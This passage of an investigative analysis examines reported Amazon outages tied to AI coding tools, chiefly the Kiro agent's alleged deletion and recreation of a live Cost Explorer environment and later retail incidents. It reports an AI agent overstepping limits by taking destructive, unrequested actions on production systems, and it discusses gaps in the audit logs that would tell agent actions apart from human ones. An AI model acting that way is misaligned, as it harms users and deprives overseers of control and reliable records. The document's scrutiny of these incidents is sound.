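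| Wang and colleagues | The same task with and without the reported hazard |

These studies show that agents with broad permissions quite often take actions nobody asked for, particularly when the instructions are vague. This sets agents apart from a fixed script. The studies do not show that agents are worse than people. An agent may well be less likely than a person to mistype a number, as the S3 engineer did in 2017, but more likely to delete something to finish a task. The studies also cannot show what Kiro did in December 2025.

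Amazon's statement was also weak, because a company with only one or two incidents can easily see no evidence of a difference. Suppose engineers made 100,000 changes to live systems by hand and caused 10 outages, while agents made 2,000 changes and caused one. The agents' outage rate would be five times as high, but even if agents were exactly as safe as people, there would be about an 18 percent chance of at least one outage in 2,000 changes. Amazon could truthfully say that those figures did not prove a difference, even if its agents were several times more dangerous.

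Amazon is better placed than any of these researchers to make the comparison, because it reviews its incidents and tracks how much its engineers use AI tools. It would have to compare similar jobs, since engineers may keep the riskiest repairs for themselves or, under pressure, hand them to an agent. It would also have to decide how to count an outage in which an agent ran the command but a person had set the permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that both of the reported incidents were "user error, not AI error". If it classified its records the same way, even an outage that began with an agent's own plan would count as a human mistake.

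## The disputed second incident and the retail outages of March 2026

In February, Amazon told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances", thereby accepting that there had been two incidents. One was the Cost Explorer interruption. Three employees said the other involved Amazon Q Developer. Reporters call it the second incident, although it apparently happened first. Amazon then called the newspaper's claim about this incident "entirely false", but did not deny that an incident had occurred.

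In early March, Amazon's online store suffered several outages, and leaked documents listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents. The outages were unrelated to Cost Explorer, but Amazon responded to the reports much as it had in February. This time, however, it described what the AI tool had done.

### Three statements about the second incident

In its first statement, which GeekWire relays from the February article, Amazon acknowledged a second incident but denied that it had affected any "customer-facing AWS service". In its blog post the next day, Amazon rejected the claim "that a second event impacted AWS". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere within Amazon.

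All three statements can be true. Suppose a team in the retail business asked Q Developer for help with a program that tracks warehouse stock, and the program went down because an engineer made a mistake. There would have been two incidents involving AI tools, with user error in both, and the second would not have affected AWS. The Financial Times would have reported a real incident but placed it in the wrong part of Amazon.

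The phrase "customer-facing" doesn't fit this explanation well. If the incident had nothing to do with AWS, Amazon could have said so. Instead it ruled out only services that customers use, which left open the possibility that an internal AWS system had failed, such as a tool for AWS's own engineers. The newspaper may well have understood the statement that way. It had also heard from a senior AWS employee about "at least two production outages", which would most naturally mean outages at AWS. If an internal AWS system did fail, Amazon's first statement was still accurate, but its blog post was wrong on any ordinary reading.

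People could also disagree in good faith about where the incident happened. Amazon's other businesses run much of their software on AWS, as outside customers do. If a retail engineer deleted something in the team's own AWS account, an employee might loosely call the result an AWS outage, even though AWS had worked correctly.

The second incident seems most likely to have happened outside AWS. The spokesperson's claim was specific, and many employees could have contradicted it. But Amazon gave no details to support it, and the Financial Times repeated in March that AWS had suffered two such incidents. A newspaper would normally check with its sources again before repeating something a company had called entirely false, though the sources could have made the same mistake both times.

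Which system failed, how long the failure lasted and what part the assistant played are still unknown, and the date is known only as "recent months". Amazon has never described the user's error, whereas for December it mentioned a misconfigured role. With so few details, the incident provides little evidence about whether AI tools were causing outages at Amazon, and no evidence about Kiro.

### A bad week for Amazon's store

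On Monday 2 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's website began to see incorrect delivery times at checkout. The fault produced about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Business Insider, which reported on Amazon's internal reviews, put the lost orders at nearly 120,000 and wrote that one review listed Amazon Q as a primary contributor. NDTV's summary of that report also links one of the outages to Amazon's "AI coding assistant Q", presumably Q Developer. The 2 March fault cannot be the disputed second incident, because the Financial Times had written about that incident in February.

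The store failed more visibly on Thursday 5 March. For about six hours, some shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account details. More than 22,000 people reported problems to Downdetector, a website that collects outage complaints (Rogelberg 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Most people who cannot load a shop never file a report, so the number affected was probably much higher. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", the release of a new version of a program.

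Cost Explorer's failure in December was tiny by comparison. Amazon says that no customer even asked about it.

### The briefing note

Amazon's retail technology teams hold a weekly meeting called "This Week in Stores Tech". The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the 10 March meeting, along with emails from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the store's software. Treadwell told staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". The note described a "trend of incidents" over several months with a "high blast radius", meaning that the damage spread far beyond the original fault. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors.

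*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four high-severity incidents had hit the store in a single week, and that the pattern went back to the third quarter of 2025. It also summarises an account by CNBC, which obtained internal documents. In that account, Treadwell acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI.

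This is better evidence than the Financial Times had in February, which came from what unnamed people remembered or had heard. In March, two news organisations had read documents, some of which a named executive, Treadwell, had written for colleagues who knew the systems. He also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of AI at a company that was urging its engineers to use it. But a "factor" in a "trend" is vague, and the note, as reported, did not specify how many incidents involved AI or how much it had contributed to each.

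"Gen-AI assisted changes" also covers more than AI-written code, because an engineer can ask an assistant which settings to edit or commands to type to change a live system. A user's post on the website of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, quotes Treadwell's memo as describing AI tools "supplementing or accelerating production change instructions" in ways that led to unsafe practices. The post is a weak source, but if the quotation is accurate, Treadwell was worried at least partly about engineers using AI to work out how to change live systems, which is close to what Amazon later described.

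### The deleted reference to AI

Someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Roytburg cites the Financial Times for this, which saw both versions. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites CNBC and adds that both organisations had viewed documents with the original wording. The accounts don't conflict, so the deletion very likely happened.

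The deletion is harder to interpret, because neither Roytburg nor Nolan reports who made it or why. People who write up an outage often begin with a list of suspected causes and cross some off as they learn more. If AI tools had played a part in only one of that week's incidents, as Amazon says, an editor might have thought the line misleading. But less than three weeks earlier, Amazon had publicly insisted that AI was not to blame for an outage, so a manager who expected the document to leak would have had good reason to remove the line.

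The second explanation would reflect badly on Amazon, but it would not make the original line true. Treadwell's reported remark about safeguards is more useful evidence of what Amazon's managers believed, because it does not depend on why anyone edited a document.

### Amazon's reply of 11 March

Amazon responded on 11 March with a post titled "Correcting the Financial Times report about recent Amazon.com service incidents and AI". It objected to the suggestion that AI-written code had caused several outages, and described the meeting as a routine weekly review where the team discussed a few unrelated outages from one week.

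Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said that it had dealt with the issue and updated its internal guidance. It also denied that AWS was involved and that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

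This explanation covers the mistake, its source and the tool's part in it, and is fuller than any Amazon has given for the December incident. Yet in the same post Amazon wrote that the cause "was unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

Those claims are hard to reconcile. The engineer was following advice from an AI tool, and the advice was wrong. Amazon's word "inferred" even suggests that the wiki did not state the advice explicitly and that the tool had derived it. Quinn wrote, rightly, that this was "not the defense Amazon thinks it is". Amazon can still fairly say that the engineer should have checked the advice, that somebody should have updated the wiki, and that a single mistake should not have been able to spread so far, and all of these problems are worth fixing.

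An engineer who read the old page directly might have made the same mistake, but a wiki page usually shows when it was last edited, and an engineer may know that its author left years ago. An assistant's answer can easily omit those warnings. David Loker, a vice-president at CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan that AI tools have particular trouble at large companies with a lot of old code, because they find less documentation there. Out-of-date documentation can be worse than none, because the tool can base a confident answer on it.

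Business Insider's report makes the phrase "unrelated to AI" look even weaker. If only one incident that week involved an AI tool, and a review listed Amazon Q as a primary contributor to the 2 March outage, then the incident with the outdated wiki was very probably that outage. Amazon would then have told the public that the cause had nothing to do with AI while one of its own reviews listed an AI tool among the main contributors. Business Insider may have seen an early draft that Amazon later revised, and a contributor is not necessarily the root cause. Even so, the post gives no indication that such a review existed.

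The post also covers only one week of outages, while the briefing note described a trend over several months. Amazon's count of AI-related incidents could be right for that week even if AI tools had contributed to earlier incidents. The post gives no number for the earlier months and does not mention the note's wording.

The term "AI-written code" is also narrow. Many engineers now accept suggestions from an AI assistant as they type, and Amazon did not say how much of a program an AI tool must produce for it to count as AI-written. The faulty release of 5 March may have contained no AI suggestions, or it may have contained some but too few to meet a strict definition.

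### The reported rule on senior sign-off

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Tom's Hardware describes a broader rule, under which senior engineers must approve anyone's AI-assisted changes before release. Amazon denied having any such rule, both in its post and in a statement to Rogelberg.

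Amazon tightened its approvals for code changes at about this time. NDTV reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of the systems that most directly affect shoppers, which required engineers to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. The Safety Mag reports that the reset also included automated checks against Amazon's central engineering rules. The aim was to add "controlled friction", a phrase CNBC also found in Treadwell's note.

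As reported, these requirements depend on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether the engineer uses AI. Amazon could therefore accurately deny having a new rule for "engineers working with AI tools" while requiring extra approval from everyone who works on those 335 systems, including the many who use AI. Such a denial would give most readers the wrong idea.

That does not fully explain the original report, which was specifically about junior engineers and AI. Treadwell might have proposed the rule and then replaced it with the broader reset, perhaps because reviewers cannot reliably tell which changes were made with AI assistance. The newspaper might also have mistaken a suggestion in the email for a decision. Amazon could clear this up by publishing the email.

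An Amazon engineer, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that people now depend on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", which may explain why a manager would want more review. This is one person's opinion and doesn't concern a particular outage. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, similarly told Rogelberg that Amazon's assistant Q helps engineers produce more code faster, which can disrupt the way a company checks and releases that code.

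### What the Financial Times corrected

In its March post, Amazon wrote that other outlets had repeated false claims "even after the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions", but it did not say which assertions had been corrected. Rogelberg, Roytburg, Nolan and Quinn all wrote about the March reports on or after the day of the post, and none describes a correction.

The most likely candidates for the correction are the claims that Amazon disputed in the post, about AI-written code, AWS and the approval rule, but this is only a guess. The newspaper may have fixed something smaller, such as its description of the meeting.

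The claim about AWS would be the most important of these for the December dispute. If the Financial Times had withdrawn its statement that AWS suffered two incidents, it would have conceded Amazon's main point about the second one. Amazon would surely have wanted to publicize that concession, but its post does not mention one. Amazon's remark about corrections refers only to the March reporting, not to the original story about Kiro, and Nolan was still citing the newspaper's account of Kiro on 18 March.

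### How March bears on the December dispute

By 11 March, Amazon had attributed three incidents involving AI tools to user error. Some later accounts, including the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), conflate them, so the table compares them.

| | Second incident | December interruption | Retail incident of March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Unknown; before the February article | Mid-December 2025 | Early March 2026, probably 2 March |
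| Part of Amazon | Outside AWS, according to Amazon | AWS | Online store |
| AI tool | Amazon Q Developer, according to three employees | Kiro, according to four people | Probably Amazon Q |
| What the tool did | Unknown | Deleted and recreated a live environment, according to four people | Gave an engineer inaccurate advice, according to Amazon |
| Known effect | None reported | Cost Explorer unavailable in mainland China | Probably nearly 120,000 lost orders |

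The March incident is the only one for which Amazon has said what the AI tool did. Amazon wrote that the cause was unrelated to AI although, by its own account, an engineer had acted on an AI tool's bad advice. If it used the same standard in February, it could have written "user error, not AI" even if Kiro had deleted the environment exactly as the four sources described, so the phrase is poor evidence against their account.

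It is not evidence for their account either. The same standard would also let Amazon say "not AI" if Kiro had only carried out an engineer's explicit order. Nothing reported from the March documents concerns Cost Explorer. The documents come from a different business with its own managers and systems. In the one incident that Amazon explained, a person followed advice, whereas Kiro allegedly acted by itself. An AI tool's part in a retail outage in March therefore cannot establish what another tool did to a billing service in China three months earlier.

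In February, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Less than three weeks later, a briefing note for its retail engineers listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend that had begun the previous year. The note does not flatly contradict the statement. AI-assisted changes could contribute to many outages simply because engineers make so many of them, and the people who answered the newspaper in February may not have known what the retail teams were finding. But somebody at Amazon evidently thought the pattern worth raising with senior engineers, and the company did not hint at that concern in its public statements.

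## What outsiders can check, and how the story changed in retelling

Amazon explained its March incident in a sentence about an outdated wiki page, but it has never given a comparable account of the December one. It probably has the records to write one. Its engineers review incidents in a Correction of Error (COE), AWS can log the commands it receives, and Kiro can save its conversation with the user. Amazon has released none of these records for December, but its published guides to all of them let an outsider work out roughly what they would show.

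### The Correction of Error

AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* is a guide for customers who want to copy Amazon's method. A team following it records how many customers an incident affected and writes a timeline. The timeline starts with the first trigger, such as a faulty release, even if nobody noticed the problem until later, and ends when service returns to normal. The team must explain any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes. If the Cost Explorer team followed this guide, its COE would confirm or correct the 13-hour figure and show how much of that time went to rebuilding.

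Amazon looks for causes with a technique called "the five whys". The team asks why the problem happened, then why that happened, and continues until it has the whole chain of causes. In the guide's example, a typing error causes a problem, and the team then asks why nothing caught the error. According to the guide, "human error" may point to a missing check, so a team should always ask why the error was possible.

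By that standard, "user error" is only a partial explanation. Amazon publicly attributed the error to the misconfigured role but explained no further. The next questions would be why the role was so broad and why an engineer could use it without a colleague's approval.

What a COE finds also depends on which question the team asks first. Asking why AWS accepted the deletion soon leads to the role, while asking why anyone tried to delete a live environment leads to Kiro's plan or the engineer's instructions. A thorough team would pursue both questions, but a COE that covered only why AWS accepted the deletion could be accurate and still contain little about the agent.

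Surfing Complexity's *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025) makes a broader objection to the method. It was published on 20 December, two months before the Kiro story became public. It accepts that people can always find a software defect or a human mistake after an incident, but argues that the phrase "correction of error" misrepresents the part these play. Defects are everywhere, and most of them do not cause an outage on any given day. The same is true of overly broad roles, so finding one after an outage does not fully explain why the outage happened when it did.

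A COE ends with a list of actions, each with an owner and a due date. AWS says the average is six to eight actions. Amazon has named only a few of its safeguards from December, so the full list might show whether any of them concerned Kiro.

### The log of commands

CloudTrail is the AWS service that logs requests made in a customer's account. An entry for a deleted stack would normally show when the request arrived, which stack it was for and which role the sender used. The logs would settle whether anyone used CloudFormation, as Quinn believes, and give a good idea of how much Kiro or the engineer deleted. CloudTrail also logs changes to roles, so older entries could show who gave this role overly broad permissions.

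Several engineers may share a role. AWS can require each of them to give a session name when they start using it, and recommends this as a way to tell them apart in the log. Amazon therefore probably knows whose session it was.

It is harder to tell whether a request came from the engineer or from an agent using the engineer's keys. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns customers against letting agents reuse people's roles, because that makes it "impossible to distinguish agent actions from human actions in audit logs". Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's own AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, which is very close to what AWS warns against.

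"Impossible" is a little too strong, because some tools mark their requests. Each request includes a short text, called a user agent, that identifies the program that sent it. AWS News Feed's *Controlling AWS API Calls from Amazon Q Developer* (2025) summarises an AWS post from September 2025, three months before the interruption. According to the summary, Amazon Q Developer automatically added a marker to requests it made through AWS's command-line program. Customers could use the marker to let the assistant read data but not change anything.

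Kiro's terminal version may have inherited this marker, since it was the Amazon Q command-line program under a new name. AWS says it renamed the program on 17 November 2025, about a month before the interruption. It is unclear whether the marker survived the change, or whether the Cost Explorer engineers were using the terminal version at all.

The marker could also go missing. In *AWS_EXECUTION_ENV not propagated when executing shell scripts containing AWS CLI commands*, a user called ymhiroki reported that the editor version of Amazon Q added the marker only when the command it was about to run contained "aws". If the assistant ran a script that contained AWS commands, CloudTrail logged them without the marker. An agent that rebuilds an environment might well use a script. A missing marker on the deletion would therefore prove very little, though its presence would be good evidence that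 an AI tool sent the command.

AWS was introducing a more reliable label at about this time. At its re:Invent conference in December 2025, it previewed servers that pass an agent's requests on to other AWS services, according to its security blog. These servers now label every request, and the sender cannot forge the label. However, AWS cautions in another post that coding assistants such as Kiro can bypass the servers by running an ordinary command, which sends the request straight to AWS with the developer's keys and no label. To use the label, the Cost Explorer engineers would also have had to adopt a preview product within a couple of weeks.

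The times of the requests might help show whether an agent sent them. An agent can send many requests within seconds, faster than anyone can type, but a script can do the same.

Even a perfect marker would show only that Kiro sent the deletion request. The engineer might have told it to, and an investigator would need the engineer's conversation with Kiro to rule that out.

### The conversation with Kiro

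Companies that use Kiro can log their engineers' prompts and Kiro's replies, with a user ID and time for each entry. A log of the December session would show whether the engineer asked for a repair or a deletion, the most important fact missing from the public accounts. It might also show whether anyone told Kiro that the system was live.

According to Kiro's *Logging user prompts*, the log exists only if an administrator has turned it on. The October 2026 version of that page covers both the editor and the terminal, but in April 2026 Kiro described logging only for the editor. So in December 2025, a company may not have been able to use this feature to collect conversations its engineers had in the terminal. Amazon may have had other arrangements for its own staff.

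There might be a second copy of the conversation, even if nothing was logged centrally. Kiro has terminal commands that list a user's saved sessions and reopen an earlier one.

The sample chat log in Kiro's documentation has fields for the request, the reply, the user and the time, but none for whether the user approved a command or whether the command ran. A log in that format could show that Kiro proposed deleting the environment, but not whether a person agreed. The command that started the session could help, because it would show whether the engineer had told Kiro to trust every tool from the outset.

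CloudTrail would not fill this gap by itself. AWS's *How do I use CloudTrail to log Amazon Q Developer events* explains that CloudTrail does not log the assistant's own activity in the editor or terminal by default, and hides the text of prompts even when a customer turns that logging on. In the disputed second incident, Amazon itself may have had to rely on the employee's memory if nobody had enabled prompt logging for Amazon Q Developer.

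The strongest evidence would be the conversation and the CloudTrail log, read together. If Kiro proposed a deletion at 10:02 and AWS received the matching request at 10:03, there would be little doubt that the request came from Kiro. The conversation might also include Kiro's reasons for the deletion, but a language model's explanation of why it produced an output is not always reliable.

### Whether AWS owed the public a summary

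The security blogger at flyingpenguin complained in February that a company once known for detailed incident reports had published no timeline, analysis of the cause or explanation of what Kiro did. This is a fair description of Amazon's blog post, but AWS had not broken its own rule on public reports.

AWS promises a Post-Event Summary only when an issue has broad customer impact and involves a serious technical failure. The failure can be a total loss of power, a significant network failure, or one that affects a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure or APIs, or of "control plane" requests, which create, change or delete resources.

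The December interruption might meet the technical part of this test. If Cost Explorer stopped working throughout mainland China, all of the service in that partition failed, but AWS does not specify whether it measures the percentage within one region or worldwide. The interruption almost certainly does not meet the customer-impact part, because customers lost only a billing tool.

AWS has also declined to publish a summary of an outage that hurt customers more. Data Center Knowledge reported that some customers who depended on one availability zone, a group of data centres within a region, learned of the failure from their own customers. Executives were pressing the affected customers' teams for a plan to prevent a repeat. About a month later, AWS had still not explained the cause, and a spokesperson said it does not publish a summary "for every service event".

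So the missing summary is not a sign that AWS was hiding something unusual. But its rule doesn't prevent it from publishing a shorter account voluntarily, and it had an obvious occasion to do so when it accused a newspaper of getting the story wrong.

### Later statements from Amazon

In April 2026, Steve Tarcza, a director in Amazon's retail business, said at an AWS event in London, "Nothing ships without someone looking at it and validating it." *Amazon’s Internal Probe*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, adds that a person must explicitly approve every change, including releases and changes to infrastructure. If that is accurate, Tarcza's team works under a stricter rule than the "peer review for production access" that AWS announced. But he was describing a retail team, so his remark is not evidence of how AWS runs Cost Explorer or what its engineers did in December.

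AWS's advice to customers is more relevant. Its security post warning about unlabelled requests, written after the conference preview, describes agents as a distinct danger. AWS explains that developers can hold broad permissions because their judgment acts as a safeguard, whereas an agent with the same permissions "operates without that judgment at machine speed". In one of the post's examples, an agent analysing storage costs wrongly concludes that live data is unused and deletes it.

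The post partly supports what Amazon said in February. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to limit the role accordingly. But AWS's security staff also think a broad role is more dangerous when an agent uses it, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that a misconfigured role is the same problem whether a person or an AI tool is using it.

### How the incident databases recorded it

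Researchers who study AI failures often start from public incident databases, so a label there can reach more people than the article it is based on. Two such databases cover the December interruption, and both have labels that the evidence doesn't fully support.

The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm involving AI, created entry 1442 for the incident on 5 April 2026. According to its carefully worded description, engineers "allegedly" let Kiro make changes, Kiro "reportedly" deleted and recreated part of the environment, and Amazon disputed this account.

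The labels below the description omit the "reportedly" and Amazon's denial. A program sorted the incident into categories developed at MIT and entered "AI" as the main cause. The heading is for the entity that "is presented as" the main cause, so the label can be read as a summary of the press coverage. But a researcher who downloads the database and counts the incidents caused by AI will include this one.

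The entry also lists Cost Explorer as an AI system implicated in the incident and as an alleged developer, alongside AWS and Kiro. Cost Explorer was the billing tool that failed, and nobody has alleged that it caused the outage.

Five reports support the entry, but they are not all independent. Three are news stories based on the same Financial Times article, which is not among the five. The other two are Amazon's reply and a blog post.

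The blog post *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) gives a five-step timeline in which Kiro acts "without asking for permission first" and AWS engineers then investigate and discover what it has done. The Financial Times did not report any such discovery, and neither side has established whether Kiro asked for permission. The post also describes the 13-hour interruption as a 13-hour recovery. A reader who follows the database's links to check the story may take this timeline for independent confirmation.

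The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds and classifies AI incidents. Its summary, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, is labelled "AI generated" and carries a warning not to report it as the OECD's view. The summary reports at least two AWS outages after Kiro made "unauthorized changes to production environments", and attributes the 13-hour one to Kiro's "malfunction".

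The February article does not support the word "unauthorized". Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?*, state that engineers "allowed" Kiro to make certain changes. The engineers may not have foreseen the deletion, and no second person approved it, but that is different from an agent acting without permission.

The monitor's summary presents a "malfunction" as a reported fact, but neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources made that judgment. Amazon blamed the role, and the sources described an agent that used the permissions it had. A coding agent that deletes a live system has arguably malfunctioned by definition, but that would be a conclusion about Kiro. The summary also attributes both outages to Kiro, although employees linked the other one to Amazon Q Developer.

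### Details that changed in retelling

Most errors in later accounts overstate the size of the outage or the agent's independence. Some appeared within a day of the February article.

Reuters reported on 20 February, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that AWS had suffered "at least two outages in December". The Financial Times had dated only the Kiro interruption to December and placed the other one earlier, without giving a date. By the next day, a Slashdot update had added to the mistake by saying the Financial Times had reported that Kiro "caused two outages in an AWS service in December", which gives both incidents the same month, tool and service. The opening of the Financial Times article, which appears just below the update, contradicts it.

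The February article described the December interruption as a 13-hour interruption to one system. Any description of it as "global" confuses it with the October 2025 outage. The two are easy to confuse because news stories often mention them together. The Reuters story, for instance, ends by mentioning the "global disruption" of October.

The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) states that Kiro "normally requires sign-off from two humans", and Gizmodo made the same claim. The Financial Times described the second approval as a practice among Amazon's engineers, not a feature of Kiro. The difference affects the blame, because if two approvals were built into Kiro, either the product failed or someone disabled a serious safeguard, whereas if the rule applied to engineers, the gap was in Amazon's procedures.

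Gizmodo also wrote that Kiro "was working autonomously when it came across an issue", which suggests that the agent found a problem by itself. In the original report, engineers had let it make changes. OODA Loop's short brief, *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, misspells the agent's name as "Koiro" and says it decided to "erase" the environment. The last line spells the name correctly and says Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, but a reader who stops earlier would not learn that the deletion was part of a drastic repair.

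Descriptions of the task given to Kiro became more specific with each retelling. The Financial Times reported only "certain changes" and "an issue". flyingpenguin then called the issue a bug. Docker, a company that sells software for isolating programs, later called it "a small bug" and quoted the engineer's request as "check the cost explorer issue in cn-northwest and propose a fix". Docker gives no source for this wording.

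"cn-northwest" is AWS's code for Ningxia, the location of the Cost Explorer addresses for mainland China, so that detail is probably right. The request looks like an illustration, but it appears in a numbered account of how the incident "unfolded". It also changes the story considerably, because if the engineer asked only for a proposal, Kiro went against its instructions by making changes. None of the four sources is reported to have alleged that.

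Docker also links the December interruption to lost retail orders, saying it "set the conditions" for failures in March that lost Amazon an estimated 6.3 million orders. Docker itself attributes those losses to the six-hour failure of the online store on 5 March, which had nothing to do with Cost Explorer. It also treats the March briefing note about a "trend of incidents" as a product of the investigation into December, but Amazon's retail managers wrote that note for a meeting about their own systems. The February article cannot support any of these claims because it came out before the March outages. Docker's article recommends its own product as the remedy, so a larger disaster helps its argument.

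The opposite mix-up appeared in the academic literature in August 2026. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, states that Amazon attributed the March retail outages to "misconfigured access controls". Amazon gave that explanation for December. For March, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. Fortune (2026) had kept the two explanations separate in an article on 18 March.

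The review is more careful than most retellings. It grades its 123 sources by reliability and cites archived copies of web pages that might change. Those precautions help a reader judge whether a source is trustworthy, but they do not show whether a genuine statement has been attached to the wrong event. This error happens to favour Amazon, because it replaces the company's clearest admission that an AI tool gave bad advice with an explanation that does not involve AI.
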